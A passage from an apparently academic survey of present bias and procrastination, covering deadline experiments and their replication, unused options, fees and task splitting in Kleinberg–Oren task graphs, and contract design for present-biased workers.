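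In their second study, a controlled experiment, sixty people had three weeks to proofread three meaningless texts, each containing 100 planted errors. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day they were late. The researchers randomly assigned each person a deadline every seven days, deadlines of their own choosing, or a single deadline at the end. People with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, were late by the fewest days and earned the most. Those with a single deadline did worst on all three measures.

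*Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) describes two later experiments with stricter deadlines that found the opposite. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011), in *Field and Online Experiments on Self-Control*, offered participants $95 for studying 75 hours in a particular place over five weeks, and nothing for less. More than 60 percent of those who could spread the hours as they liked succeeded, compared with about 40 percent of those who also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks.

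In *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2020) paid participants for each task they finished and accepted nothing after the deadline. Participants with deadlines did worse. Bisin and Hyndman attribute this to people waiting until shortly before the deadline and then finding the task harder than they had expected.

Differences in design could explain the conflicting results. In the proofreading study, people could hand in partly finished work, or hand it in late for a fee, so a bad week cost them a few dollars. In the two later experiments, an unfinished task earned nothing, so a bad week could cost a participant the whole payment, as with the student who fell ill.

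Hyndman and Bisin repeated the proofreading study as closely as they could and published the replication in *Psychological Science* in 2026. They randomly assigned 124 participants to the same three conditions, but doubled both the pay per error and the penalty for lateness. Errors found, days late and earnings did not differ significantly between the conditions. The test statistics were between 0.18 and 0.35, and significance required about 3.07. An earlier run with 120 participants gave nearly the same results.

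In the original study, everyone apparently completed all three texts, but in the replication only about two in five participants did. Participants with evenly spaced deadlines submitted the largest share of their texts, 52 percent, but the conditions did not differ significantly on this measure either. Still, as one would expect in a sound experiment, people who reported spending more time on a text found more errors, and those who did well on one text did well on the others.

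The replication was not exact. Ariely and Wertenbroch could not provide the original instructions, more than 20 years had passed, and participants worked on a computer rather than on paper. Hyndman and Bisin argue that these changes should have made people more likely to finish. They also point out that the average payments reported in 2002 do not match the reported payment rule, under which many participants should have lost money. Ariely told them that, as far as he remembered, this problem had never come up.

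The replication was large enough to detect an effect of the original size, but it could have missed a much smaller one. The average effect could also be near zero if deadlines helped participants who would have procrastinated and hurt those who had good reasons to wait. Hyndman and Bisin conclude that intermediate deadlines get people to finish tasks earlier but do not improve their performance overall.

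## Why can an option nobody takes change what the worker does?

If a principal removes every option except the one a present-biased worker would actually take, the worker may never start the project. Workers start a project because they have a plan for finishing it, and a present-biased worker may need that plan to start even if they later abandon it.

### The doctorate with only one route left

In the doctoral example, the advisor got the student to do the project d–t by removing only d–e. Leaving only the route s-a-d-t would have failed, because its perceived cost at the start is 8⅓, above the student's limit of 8. For the student to start with only that route available, the advisor would have to raise the reward from 24 to 25.

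A reward of 24 is enough if the route through b and c is also open, even though the student goes from a to d and never reaches b.

At the start, the student discounts all the projects after the first equally and so compares their total effort, which is 6 through b and c and 7 through d. At a, the next project counts in full, and it takes 2 units of effort on the way to b but only 1 on the way to d. The student therefore prefers the route through b and c at the start but switches to preferring d at a.

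An unused route has this effect only if it takes less effort in total than the route taken, but more effort right away. Suppose two routes part at some point. The unused one starts with a task of cost c₁ and has a total remaining cost of D₁, and the one taken starts with a task of cost c₂ and has a total remaining cost of D₂. Before reaching that point, the worker plans to take the first route if D₁ is less than D₂. On arrival, the worker turns away from it if

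(1 − β)(c₁ − c₂) > β(D₂ − D₁).

For the doctoral student, the left side is ⅔ × (2 − 1) = ⅔ and the right side is ⅓ × (7 − 6) = ⅓. For a time-consistent worker, β = 1 and the left side is zero, so no route can have this effect. The reward needed to get the worker to start falls by D₂ − D₁, which is 1 in the example.

An unused option can also harm the worker. In the original doctorate, the student never does the project d–t, but its availability makes the route through d look easy from a. The student therefore goes to d, then does d–e and e–t instead. Without d–t, the student at a would perceive an effort of 3⅓ through b and c and 4⅓ through d and e, so they would choose b and c and finish with 12 units of effort instead of 17.

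This effect depends on the student wrongly predicting their own later choice. A sophisticated student, the kind that *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* models, would foresee turning to d and would not start for a reward of 24.

### Why this is not a decoy

Sellers sometimes add an option to make another one look better. A café might offer an overpriced medium coffee so that the large one seems like a bargain. This decoy changes how customers value the large coffee when they choose, and it works even if nobody had planned to buy the medium one.

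An unused option in a task graph works differently. In Kleinberg and Oren's model, the perceived cost of a route depends only on the tasks along it. The route s-a-d-t has a perceived cost of 8⅓ at the start, and the rest of it has a perceived cost of 3 at a, whether or not the route through b and c is open. The open route matters because the student prefers it when setting out, and this preference gets them to a.

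The timing also differs, because a decoy has to be on the menu when the customer chooses, whereas the advisor could close the route through b and c as soon as the student reached a, and the student would still go to d. Real workers may respond to both effects, and an experimenter could separate them by withdrawing the unused option just before the worker chooses.

### Projects that no single route can get done

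An advisor who only wants the student to graduate does not need an unused route, because the student will also finish if s-a-b-c-t is the only route open. Kleinberg and Oren at first expected this to hold in general, so that whenever some menu gets the worker to the goal, a menu with a single route would do so too. They then found a counterexample with five tasks:

| Arrow | s–a | a–b | b–t | a–c | c–t |
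| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The reward is 12 and β = ½, so the worker quits if the perceived cost exceeds 6. At the start, the perceived cost is 2 + ½ × (6 + 2) = 6 through b and 2 + ½ × (3 + 6) = 6.5 through c, so the worker starts, planning to go through b. At a, the perceived cost is 6 + ½ × 2 = 7 through b, which is too high, and 3 + ½ × 6 = 6 through c. The worker therefore goes to c and finishes with the task that costs 6.

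If the principal leaves only the route through b, the worker does the first task and quits at a. If the principal leaves only the route through c, the worker never starts. To get the worker to finish, the principal would have to offer 14 with only the b route open or 13 with only the c route open, but 12 is enough with both open.

A principal may have to remove one option and keep another. *Time-Inconsistent Planning: Simple Motivation Is Hard to Find* (Fomin and Strømme, 2019) describes a student on a five-day course with a reward of 59 and β = 1/3, who drops out if the perceived cost exceeds 19⅔. The student can follow an even schedule that costs 6 on the first day and 10 on each of the others. On the second day, the student can switch to a lighter schedule that costs 6 that day and then 10, 16 and 10 on the remaining days. On the third day, the student can put off still more work, which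 leaves a cost of 21 for the last day.

The student starts out planning to follow the even schedule, which has a perceived cost of 6 + 40/3 = 19⅓. On the second day the even schedule has a perceived cost of 20 and the lighter one has 18, so the student switches. On the third day the student puts off more work, and on the last day they face a cost of 21 and drop out.

The instructor can prevent this by ruling out the last postponement. The perceived cost then stays between 10 and 19⅓ for the rest of the course, and the student finishes with 48 units of effort. The instructor must keep the even schedule available, although the student follows it only on the first day. With only the lighter schedule, the perceived cost at the start would be 6 + 42/3 = 20, so the student would never begin. The student would also drop out on the second day if the even schedule were the only option.

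### How much the principal has to leave open

Kleinberg and Oren proved that a menu never needs many unused options. Take a menu that gets the worker to the goal and from which the principal cannot remove anything without making the worker fail. Call the route that the worker follows P. Then two things hold:

1. Every arrow that is not on P lies on a detour, which is a route that leaves P at one point and rejoins it at a later one, without touching P in between.
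2. No point has more than one outgoing arrow that is not on P.

The goal is a point on P, so a separate way to the goal, such as a-b-c-t in the doctorate, counts as a detour.

To prove the first part, suppose some arrow is neither on P nor on a detour. Then either the worker cannot reach the arrow from any point on P, or no route from the arrow leads back to P, not even at the goal. In both cases, no plan the worker could make while walking along P includes the arrow. The principal could therefore remove it without changing the worker's behavior, which contradicts the assumption that the principal could remove nothing.

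For the second part, suppose that two arrows not on P leave the same point v. Call the one that leads to the goal at the lower total cost the preferred arrow, with ties broken by the fixed rule. Before the worker reaches v, both arrows lie in the future and β discounts their costs equally, so any plan that leaves P at v uses the preferred arrow. At v itself, the worker takes the arrow on P. The other arrow therefore never appears in any plan, and the principal could remove it without changing anything, which is again a contradiction.

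So on such a menu the worker has at most two ways to go on from any point, and a worker who left P would have only one until they rejoined it. A project with 20 points can have up to 190 arrows, but a menu of this kind has at most 38. The proof removes arrows without changing any of the worker's steps, so the same limits apply when the principal wants the worker to follow one particular route, as the doctoral advisor does.

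The theorem describes the shape of the menu but does not identify the route P or its detours, and a large project can have an enormous number of candidates.

### Adding an option for the worker to turn down

If a project does not already contain a useful unused option, the principal can add one. Belova and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem. The principal has a list of tasks that the worker must do, a list of arrows that could be added to the project, and a limit on how many to add. The aim is to choose arrows so that the worker reaches the goal and does all the required tasks on the way. In their example, an advisor has already settled every step of a doctorate, but the student finds the amount of work too daunting to start. The advisor looks for shortcuts that will make the doctorate look manageable but that the student will not use.

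The cost of the shortcut has to fall within a certain range. Suppose that s-a-d-t is the only route to the doctorate and that the advisor adds a single project leading from a straight to the degree. With a reward of 24, the result depends on how much effort that project takes:

| Cost of the shortcut | Perceived cost at the start | Choice at a | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6⅔ | 2 for the shortcut, 3 through d | The student takes the shortcut and skips d–t |
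| 4 | 7⅓ | 4 for the shortcut, 3 through d | The student does d–t and graduates |
| 8 | 8⅓ | not reached | The student never starts |

The shortcut works if it takes more than 3 and at most 6 units of effort. If it takes just over 3, the reward needed falls from 25 to just over 21. No added arrow can lower the reward further, because a route from a that took less than 3 units of effort would look better than going to d, and the student would take it.

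With several shortcuts, the principal has to stay within such a range for all of them together. Belova and colleagues show this with a project that has a single row of required tasks, where the principal can add shortcuts that skip some of them. They set the costs so that the worker starts only if the added shortcuts form a route with a low enough total cost, but leaves the required tasks early if that total is too low. Only one exact total works, so the principal has to pick one number from each of several lists to reach a given sum, a problem known to be hard when there are many lists.

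The problem is easier if no shortcut reaches from one part of the project into another. The principal can then work backward from the goal, handling the shortcuts in one part at a time, because a worker in an earlier part considers the later parts only in terms of the least total effort needed to finish them.

### A shortcut removed and a link added

Removing and adding sometimes work only in combination. In their 2026 paper, Belova and colleagues use the example of an engineer who has to build a tool for analyzing documents with a language model. The engineer has β = ½ and a reward of 36, and so quits if the perceived cost exceeds 18. There are four ways to do the job:

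| Route | Costs of the three steps | Perceived cost at the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s-b-f-t | 10, 2, 10 | 16 |
| s-a-d-t | 10, 8, 8 | 18 |
| s-b-e-t | 10, 10, 10 | 20 |
| s-c-f-t | 10, 10, 10 | 20 |

The team lead wants the engineer to carry out a full evaluation, step b–e. If the lead does nothing, the engineer takes s–b–f–t and skips the evaluation. If the lead removes the shortcut b–f, the engineer takes s–a–d–t, which also skips it. If the lead leaves only s–b–e–t, the engineer never starts, because 20 is more than 18.

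The lead succeeds by removing b–f and adding a link from a to b that costs 1. The engineer starts out planning to follow s-a-d-t, which has a perceived cost of 18. At a, the perceived cost is 8 + ½ × 8 = 12 for continuing through d and 1 + ½ × (10 + 10) = 11 for switching to b. The engineer switches, does the evaluation at a perceived cost of 15, and completes the last step at a cost of 10.

Here the engineer uses the new link and leaves the rest of the original route through d unused. That unused part is still necessary, because if the lead closed it, the lowest perceived cost at the start would be 20 and the engineer would not begin. The new link doesn't make the job look easier at the start, since the route s-a-b-e-t has a perceived cost of 20.5 there. It only lets the engineer change plans after the first step.

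### A reward that the family never pays

In these examples the principal pays the reward at the end, and the unused option only lowers its size. Albers and Kraft show that a principal who can promise separate rewards for separate parts of a project can attach all the pay to the unused option. They return to Alice and the family car, which by day 50 takes an effort of 1 to wash. Her family offers her 10 euros if she washes the car and then cleans her room, which takes an effort of 6. The family does not care about the room. She may stop after washing the car, but then she gets nothing.

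Alice has β = 1/3. Before she starts, she counts the effort of washing the car in full but discounts both the cleaning and the 10 euros, so the plan is worth ⅓ × (10 − 6) − 1 = ⅓ to her. She washes the car. Now the effort of cleaning counts in full, as 6, while the 10 euros still count as only 3⅓, so cleaning would leave her 2⅔ worse off than stopping. She stops, and the family has a clean car without paying her anything. If the family could only offer a reward for washing the car, it would have to pay 3 euros.

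Any promise from 9 euros up to just under 18 has the same result as 10, because 9 is enough to get Alice to start and 18 would be enough to get her to clean the room. But the result depends on her bias. With an offer of 10 euros, someone with β above 0.6 also cleans the room and collects the money, and someone with β below ¼ does not even wash the car. A time-consistent Alice would do both jobs and come out 3 ahead, so she would have no reason to complain about the offer.

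Albers and Kraft call schemes exploitative when they include rewards that the worker never claims. Kleinberg and Oren note that a rule allowing rewards only at points the worker will actually reach would exclude such schemes. Employers can also put options that workers never take into job contracts. In *Long-term Employment Relations When Agents Are Present Biased*, Englmaier, Fahn and Schwarz study firms that offer naive workers a "real" contract, which the workers end up with, and a "virtual" one, which the workers plan to choose later but never do.

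### Is the worker deceived?

Kleinberg and Oren accept that a designer who relies on an unused option may be misleading the worker, but they think this is not always so. Their example is someone who takes up the violin hoping to play in concerts. After the first lessons, the person must choose between serious practice (the harder step a–b in their five-task graph) and playing for pleasure (a–c). The person chooses to play for pleasure and ends up glad to have learned, but would not have started with only that in mind.

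The learner's only mistake at the start was about their own future choices. Concert careers exist, the learner knew how much work they take, and nobody had to invent the option or keep it open on purpose. A teacher who says nothing may know no better than the learner what will happen. The doctoral advisor and the team lead, however, know that the worker will change plans, and they arrange the menu accordingly. Alice's family goes further and makes an offer it hopes she will not accept.

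The table also shows whether each worker gains. It gives the worker's reward minus total effort, both counted in full, and compares this with the results without the unused option and without any intervention by the principal.

| Worker | Effort planned at the start | Effort spent | Gain | Gain without the unused option | Gain without any intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctoral student | 12 | 13 | 11 | 0 | 7 |
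| Violin learner | 10 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Engineer | 26 | 31 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| Alice | 7 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The doctoral student is better off than with no project to do, and better off than if the advisor had left the project alone, even though the advisor acted out of self-interest. The engineer is better off than with no job to do, but much worse off than if the lead had left the project alone, because the lead wanted an evaluation that takes effort from the engineer and adds nothing to the reward. Alice is worse off by both comparisons. Misleading a worker therefore does not always harm them, since the student gained even though the advisor knew the student's plan would not last.

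An option the worker never takes has the same effect whether or not it exists, as long as the worker believes it does. An advisor could get the student to d by describing a route through b and c that the department had already closed, and the student would never find out. That would be a lie, unlike keeping a real route open. Offering a real option is risky, though, because the principal may have misjudged the worker. A student with β above ½ would stay on the route through b and c and never do the advisor's project, and if Alice had a β above 0.6, her family would owe her 10 euros.

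## What can pay, fees and smaller steps add?

A principal can keep a worker away from an option without removing it. In the doctoral example, a fee of 1 on d–e, the first step of the student's detour, gets the student to do the advisor's project d–t, just as removing d–e did. The fee raises the detour's perceived cost at d to 3 + 1 + 7/3 = 6⅓, which is more than the cost of 6 for d–t. The student never pays the fee because they avoid d–e.

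A fee also leaves the student a way to finish if something goes wrong. Suppose the student arrives at d and finds that d–t will cost 9. If the advisor has removed d–e, the student quits, because 9 is more than 8. With a fee of 1, the student pays it, takes the detour and graduates. With a fee of 3, the detour would have a perceived cost of 8⅓, so the student would still quit. But in normal circumstances a fee of 3 keeps every student on d–t, whatever their β, while a fee of 1 does so only if β is above 2/7. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2006) likewise argue in *Incentives and Self-Control* that commitments for present-biased people need some flexibility, because people differ and face uncertain costs.

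### How much reward a fee can save

*On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) compares fees with prohibitions in task graphs, assuming that the principal does not profit from the fees, for instance because the money goes to charity. Fees can do everything that prohibitions can, because if the reward is r, a fee of r + 1 on a task has the same effect as removing it. Even a future fee counts as β(r + 1), which is more than the βr that the worker expects to gain.

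Fees can also get a worker to finish for a smaller reward than removals can. Albers and Kraft prove that the smallest reward that works with removals is at most 1/β times the smallest that works with fees, and that some projects come arbitrarily close to this limit. With β = ½, fees can therefore cut the required reward by up to half.

To see why fees cannot save more, let D be the total cost of the cheapest route. A principal who leaves only that route open never needs a reward above D/β, because the worker's perceived cost along it never exceeds D. Fees only add to costs, so the worker still perceives a cost of at least βD at the start and will not begin unless the reward is at least D.

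A version of their example with rounder numbers shows how fees can come close to the limit. A worker with β = ½ can earn a certificate either by passing an exam, which takes 10 units of effort, or by completing 100 daily lessons, which take 0.4 units each. On any day, the worker can switch to the exam by registering, which takes no effort, and take it the next day.

On the first day, registering has a perceived cost of ½ × 10 = 5, while doing a lesson and registering the next day has a perceived cost of 0.4 + 5 = 5.4, so the worker registers at once. The next day the perceived cost of the exam is 10, and the worker quits unless the reward is at least 20. Removing options does not lower this minimum reward. If registration is open early in the course, the worker uses it. If the principal closes it until near the end, the lessons look like too much work, because the perceived cost at the start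 is then 20.2.

Now the principal charges a fee of 1 for registering. Registering today has a perceived cost of 1 + 5 = 6, while doing a lesson today and registering tomorrow has a perceived cost of 0.4 + ½ × (1 + 10) = 5.9. The worker therefore does the lesson and plans to register tomorrow, and makes the same choice each day until the lessons are finished. The perceived cost never exceeds 5.9, so a reward of 11.8 is enough. With shorter lessons and a smaller fee, the principal could bring the reward close to 10.

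The fee makes the worker procrastinate over the exam, which benefits the principal. The worker puts in 40 units of effort for a reward of 11.8. The factor 1/β therefore measures how much the principal can save, not whether the worker gains. In other projects, fees save the principal nothing. The doctoral student perceives a cost of at least 8 at the start no matter how the advisor sets the fees, so the reward has to be 24 with or without them.

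### Fencing a path with fees

The size of the registration fee matters. If it is below 0.8, the worker registers at once. If it is higher than necessary, the reward has to rise too, because the worker plans to pay the fee. Albers and Kraft give a procedure that finds suitable fees for any path the principal has chosen:

1. Start at the last point before the goal and work backward along the path.
2. At each point, compare the perceived cost of staying on the path with that of each arrow that leaves it.
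3. If leaving does not already look worse than staying, add a fee that makes it look slightly worse.

Arrows never lead back to earlier points, so a new fee cannot change what the worker does later on the path, and the principal never has to revise a fee. Albers and Kraft prove that if any set of fees gets the worker along the path for a given reward, this fence of fees does so too once the reward is raised by any amount, however small.

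For the route s–a–d–t in the doctorate, the fence consists of a single fee. At d, the detour looks better than d–t by ⅔, so the fee on d–e has to be just over ⅔. No fee is needed at a, where going to b already looks worse than going to d, or at s, where the only step leads to a. If the advisor wanted the student to take the route that requires the least effort, through b and c, a fee of just over ⅓ on a–d would be enough. For the certificate, the fence has fees close to 0.8 for most of the course and none during the last 23 lessons, because the worker already prefers to finish those. It lowers the reward needed from 11.8 to just over 11.6.

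If fees for leaving a path keep the worker on it, the worker never pays them, but the threat has to be believable and the principal has to know the worker's present bias, β. The principal also has to choose the path. Finding the best one is computationally hard, but Albers and Kraft give a fast algorithm for finding a path that requires at most twice the smallest possible reward.

### Splitting a task into smaller steps

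Fees don't change the size of a task, but the principal can also split a task that is too daunting. Kleinberg and Oren work out the best way to split a task with cost c and reward r when the principal faces many workers whose β is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Suppose the task costs 75 and the reward is 100. If the task is a single step, a worker does it when 75 is at most 100β, so only the 25 percent of workers with β of at least 0.75 do it. Now suppose the task is split into a first step that costs x and a second that costs 75 − x. A worker does the second step if β is at least (75 − x)/100. At the first step, the worker compares x with β times the gain that remains after it, which is 100 − (75 − x) = 25 + x, and so starts if β is at least x/(25 + x). A smaller first step gets more workers to start, but it leaves a larger second step. At x = 25, both conditions require a β of at least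 0.5, so half of the workers finish.

For any number of steps k, let gᵢ be the reward minus the cost of all steps after step i, so g₀ = r − c and gₖ = r. Step i costs gᵢ − gᵢ₋₁, and a worker does it if this is at most βgᵢ, so β must be at least 1 − gᵢ₋₁/gᵢ. However the principal splits the task, the k ratios gᵢ₋₁/gᵢ multiply to g₀/gₖ = 1 − c/r. A worker finishes if β is at least 1 minus the smallest ratio, which is largest when all the ratios are equal. Each ratio then equals (1 − c/r)^(1/k), which is also the share of workers who finish.

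| Steps | Best costs of the steps | Share who finish | Share who finish with equal steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 25, 50 | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 14.7, 23.3, 37.0 | 63% | 50% |
| 4 | 10.4, 14.6, 20.7, 29.3 | 71% | 57% |

Without splitting the task, the principal would have to raise the reward from 100 to about 256 to get 71 percent of workers to finish.

The best steps get harder because a worker with less work left has more to gain from continuing and will accept a larger step. Since every step requires the same minimum β, anyone who starts also finishes. If the principal makes the first step too easy, some workers start but don't finish. With steps of 5 and 70, 83 percent would start but only 30 percent would finish.

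The calculation assumes that splitting a task adds no effort. Halpern and Saraf (2023), in *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents*, point out that people may need some effort to resume work after each break, and then there is a best number of steps. If every step after the first took an extra 5 units in the example, four steps would be best, with 56 percent finishing, and a fifth step would lower that share slightly.

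### Splitting a task when other routes are open

Kleinberg and Oren's worker can only continue or quit. In Halpern and Saraf's model, the principal only suggests steps, as a teacher or a to-do app might, and the worker can switch to any other route after each one. If the first step committed the worker to the rest, the principal could make that step effortless and lock the worker in. Halpern and Saraf find this implausible, so they allow switching.

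They prove that splitting a task on the lowest-cost route into k steps makes the worker treat that task as if their β were 1 − (1 − β)^k, without changing their bias toward other tasks. A worker with β = ½ acts as if β were ¾ with two steps and ⅞ with three. Each step should cost 1/(1 − β) times as much as the one before. If the worker can only continue or quit, they finish when 1 − (1 − β)^k is at least c/r, which is Kleinberg and Oren's condition in another form.

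The doctoral advisor could use this to keep the student on the route that takes the least effort. The student has β = ⅓ and leaves that route at a, where the project a–b takes 2 units of effort. If the advisor splits a–b into steps of 0.8 and 1.2, going toward b has a perceived cost of 0.8 + ⅓ × (1.2 + 4) = 2.53, compared with 3 for going to d. After the first step, the perceived cost is 1.2 + ⅓ × 4, again 2.53, so the student continues and earns the degree for 12 units of effort, as originally planned. If the advisor also splits the first project into steps of 2.4 and 3.6, the perceived cost at the start falls from 8 to 5.6 and the reward needed falls from 24 to 16.8, whereas fees and prohibitions could not lower that reward.

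Splitting every task would be a mistake, because it would make the tempting ones more tempting. The best task to split may not be on the lowest-cost route. In one of Halpern and Saraf's examples, a worker with β = ½ is drawn to the highest-cost of three routes, which has a perceived cost of 38. The lowest-cost route has a total cost of 67 but begins with a task of 65, which is too daunting even when split into three steps. The middle route has a total cost of 74.1 and begins with a task of 14. Splitting that task in the usual way, into 2, 4 and 8, fails because the last step has a perceived cost of 38.05. Steps of 3.55, 3.55 and 6.9 succeed, with a perceived cost of at most 37.05. The early steps can cover more of the task here because the worker does them while still planning to go back to the lowest-cost route, and so expects less work later.

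Splitting a job into steps can prevent very large losses from delay. In the earlier example, a worker with β = ½ kept putting off a job while its cost grew by half each day. Suppose the principal splits the job, which costs 1 on the first day, into steps of ⅓ and ⅔. The first step has a perceived cost of ⅓ + ½ × ⅔ = ⅔, and the second also costs ⅔. Waiting a day has a perceived cost of ½ × 1.5 = ¾, so the worker finishes on the first day.

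With β = ½ and twenty chances to postpone, delay can multiply the worker's total effort by at most about a million. Splitting every task into two steps lowers this limit to about 315, three steps lower it to 14, and five to just under 2. Halpern and Saraf prove that if the number of steps per task grows in proportion to the size of the graph, the worker's total effort stays within a constant factor of the minimum.

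These results about delay depend on the worker having to start over after breaking off. If the first third of the job stays done, waiting a day before the second step counts as only ½ × 1.5 × ⅔ = ½, which is less than the ⅔ for continuing now, so the worker puts the rest off. Partial progress lasts in many real tasks, such as packing a box. The case for splitting the job is therefore stronger when the worker might quit than when they might delay.

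### Pay when the employer cannot see the effort

In all these examples the principal can tell whether the worker has done a task. Economists call it moral hazard when the employer sees only results, which also depend on luck. To encourage effort, the employer must pay more after good results, but this makes the worker's income uncertain, and a worker who dislikes risk wants higher pay in return. If the job lasts for several periods, the employer can spread the reward for a good result over later wages, so that no single wage varies too much.

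Early models of present-biased workers left out this trade-off. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) assumed that the worker does not mind risk. Gilpatric (2008), in *Present-Biased Preferences, Self-Awareness and Shirking*, assumed that profit depends only on effort, so the employer can in practice observe effort. Yılmaz (2013), in *Repeated Moral Hazard with a Time-Inconsistent Agent*, studies a sophisticated worker who dislikes risk, signs a contract and then works for two periods.

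When signing the contract, the worker counts second-period pay δ times as much as first-period pay, but in the first period only βδ times as much. The promise of a later raise therefore does more to persuade the worker to sign than to make them work. Yılmaz finds that, in the first period, the employer should reward good results and punish bad ones more strongly than it would with a time-consistent worker.

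For example, suppose that hard work costs the worker 5 in each period and leads to a good result half the time, while without it the result is always bad. A wage of w is worth √w to the worker, who could get 15 per period elsewhere, and δ = 1. To make hard work worthwhile, a good result has to be worth 10 more to the worker than a bad one. The cheapest contracts are:

| Wage | Time-consistent worker | Sophisticated worker, β = ½ |
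| --- | --- | --- |
| Period 1, good or bad result | 506 or 306 | 576 or 256 |
| Period 2 after a good period 1, good or bad result | 756 or 306 | 729 or 289 |
| Period 2 after a bad period 1, good or bad result | 506 or 156 | 529 or 169 |
| Expected total | 837.5 | 845 |

Under the first contract, a good result in period 1 is worth 5 to the worker at once and 5 later through higher wages. A worker with β = ½ values this at 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 and does not work hard. Under the second contract, the same result is worth 8 at once and 4 later, which the worker values at 8 + 2 = 10. The second contract costs the employer slightly more because it concentrates the risk in the first period.

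The employer thus earns less from the sophisticated worker than from a time-consistent one with the same δ. Yılmaz finds that, under a mild condition, the employer still earns more from the sophisticated worker than from a time-consistent worker who discounts each period by βδ.

Balletta and Immordino (2013), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with a Present Biased Agent*, independently studied the same problem with any number of possible results. They found a rule for how much the first result should affect later pay. In the example, the square root of second-period pay averages 22 after a good first result, halfway between the overall average of 20 and the first-period figure of 24. In general, it lies a fraction β of the way from the average to the first-period figure, so early results affect later pay less when the bias is stronger.

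They also show that a strongly biased worker on the best contract would like to borrow against future wages, as the worker with β = ½ would here. A time-consistent worker would always like to save. Borrowing or saving could upset the contract's incentives, but banks may already prevent the borrowing by refusing to lend to the biased worker.

Present bias has the same effect as ordinary impatience if the worker does not mind risk and wages cannot fall below zero. Such a worker can always sign, do nothing and lose nothing, so the employer can count on them to accept. Only the decision to work matters, and the worker makes it like someone without the bias who discounts each period by βδ.

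Yılmaz (2015), in *Contracting with a Naïve Time-Inconsistent Agent*, finds that an employer who wants high effort earns the same from naive workers, who do not foresee their bias, as from sophisticated workers, who do, and has no reason to deceive the naive ones. This is probably because a worker who expects to work hard, and does, has no false expectation for the employer to exploit.

### Effort and pay in continuous time

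The answer changes when workers choose how hard to work and overestimate their own future effort. Rivera's *Contracting with a Present-Biased Agent* (2023) combines Laibson's discounting with a method Yuliy Sannikov published in 2008. In Sannikov's model, the employer tracks a single number, the value of the rest of the contract to the worker, which rises after good results and falls after bad ones. The more strongly this value responds to results, the harder the worker works.

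In Rivera's model the worker's effort is βμφ/θ. Here φ measures how strongly the contract responds to results, μ measures how much effort adds to results, and θ measures how quickly effort becomes unpleasant. The worker expects their future effort to be β̂μφ/θ. With β = 0.7 and β̂ = 0.9, they expect to work about 29 percent harder than they will. Results, and the pay that depends on them, then fall short of what the worker expects.

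Rivera finds that this leads the employer to offer stronger incentives and pay later. The employer promises rewards for very high performance that the worker is unlikely to achieve, much as Alice's family promised 10 euros that she never collected. Present bias also gives the employer a reason to pay a signing bonus, because beyond some point immediate cash attracts the worker more cheaply than a promise of later pay, which the worker discounts by β.

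Hernández and Possamaï (2023), in *Time-inconsistent contract theory*, study sophisticated workers with any pattern of discounting. Let f(t) be the weight the worker gives to something t months away. In their simplest case, neither side minds risk, effort a adds a to output and costs the worker ½a², and all pay comes at the end, in month T. On the day of signing, the worker weights the cost of effort in month t by f(t) and the final pay by f(T), and so wants ½a² × f(t)/f(T) in extra final pay for that effort. The employer's profit is highest when a = f(T)/f(t).

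In month t, the worker counts the effort in full and weights the final pay by f(T − t). To get that effort, the employer has to pay f(T)/(f(t) × f(T − t)) for each unit of that month's output. With constant-rate discounting this rate is always 1, so pay is a fixed amount plus total output. This is the linear contract that earlier work by Holmström and Paul Milgrom made famous. With any other pattern of discounting, the employer generally has to pay a different rate for output depending on when the worker produces it.

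On a ten-month project, an employer whose worker has the hyperbolic weights f(t) = 1/(1 + 0.3t) pays 1.56 per unit of output in month 5, compared with 1 at the beginning and end. When signing, the worker sees effort in month 5 as distant and agrees to it for little pay, so the employer wants a lot of it. When month 5 comes, the worker discounts the final pay heavily and needs a higher rate to do the work. The worker's effort rises from 0.25 at the start to 0.625 in month 5 and 1 at the end, while a time-consistent worker with the same f(10) would go from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1. Effort rises toward payday for both workers, a pattern economists have looked for in workplaces.

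How a stronger bias affects the timing of effort depends on the form of discounting. Hernández and Possamaï find that sophisticated workers with more strongly hyperbolic discounting work harder early on, while under a smooth version of β-δ discounting, workers with a lower β postpone effort. They also find that linear contracts can still be optimal when both sides dislike risk if the worker discounts the satisfaction from their final net income, but not if the worker discounts the income itself.

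In general, the employer has to keep track of a separate value for each date, rather than the single number in Sannikov's model, because the worker judges the contract differently at every date. Possamaï and Talbi (2025), in *Optimal control of Volterra integral diffusions and application to contract theory*, treat all these values as one point in an infinite-dimensional space. This lets them describe the employer's best profit with a single equation, which they apply to a contract with a sophisticated worker.

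## How hard is it to find the best menu?

In the doctoral example, the advisor can find the right project to remove by trying a few possibilities. In *Principal-Agent Problems with Present-Biased Agents*, Oren and Soker ask whether a principal can do this efficiently in general. In their model, every task has a cost to the worker and a value to the principal. If the worker reaches the goal, the principal gains the total value of the tasks done on the way. The principal wants the menu that gets the worker to the goal with the highest total value.

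Suppose the advisor values the project d–t at 10 and every other project at 1. If the advisor removes nothing, the student goes through d and e, and the advisor gains 4. If the advisor removes d–e, the student does d–t and the advisor gains 12. The doctorate has eight arrows, and the advisor can keep or remove each one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 menus. The student reaches the degree with only 16 of them. Twelve lead through b and c, three lead through d–t, and the full menu leads through e. The three that lead through d–t differ only in whether the advisor removes d–e, e–t or both.

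Each additional arrow doubles the number of menus. A project with 40 arrows has about 1.1 trillion menus, and a computer that checked a million a second would need almost 13 days to check them all. With 60 arrows, the same computer would need more than 36,000 years.

### Checking a menu and searching for one

Checking a single menu is easy, even in a large project. The principal works backward from the goal to find the least total cost of reaching it from every point, then follows the worker from the start to see whether they ever quit. A worker who is indifferent between two tasks could do either, so Albers and Kraft delete every arrow the worker would not take and then check all the points the worker could still reach.

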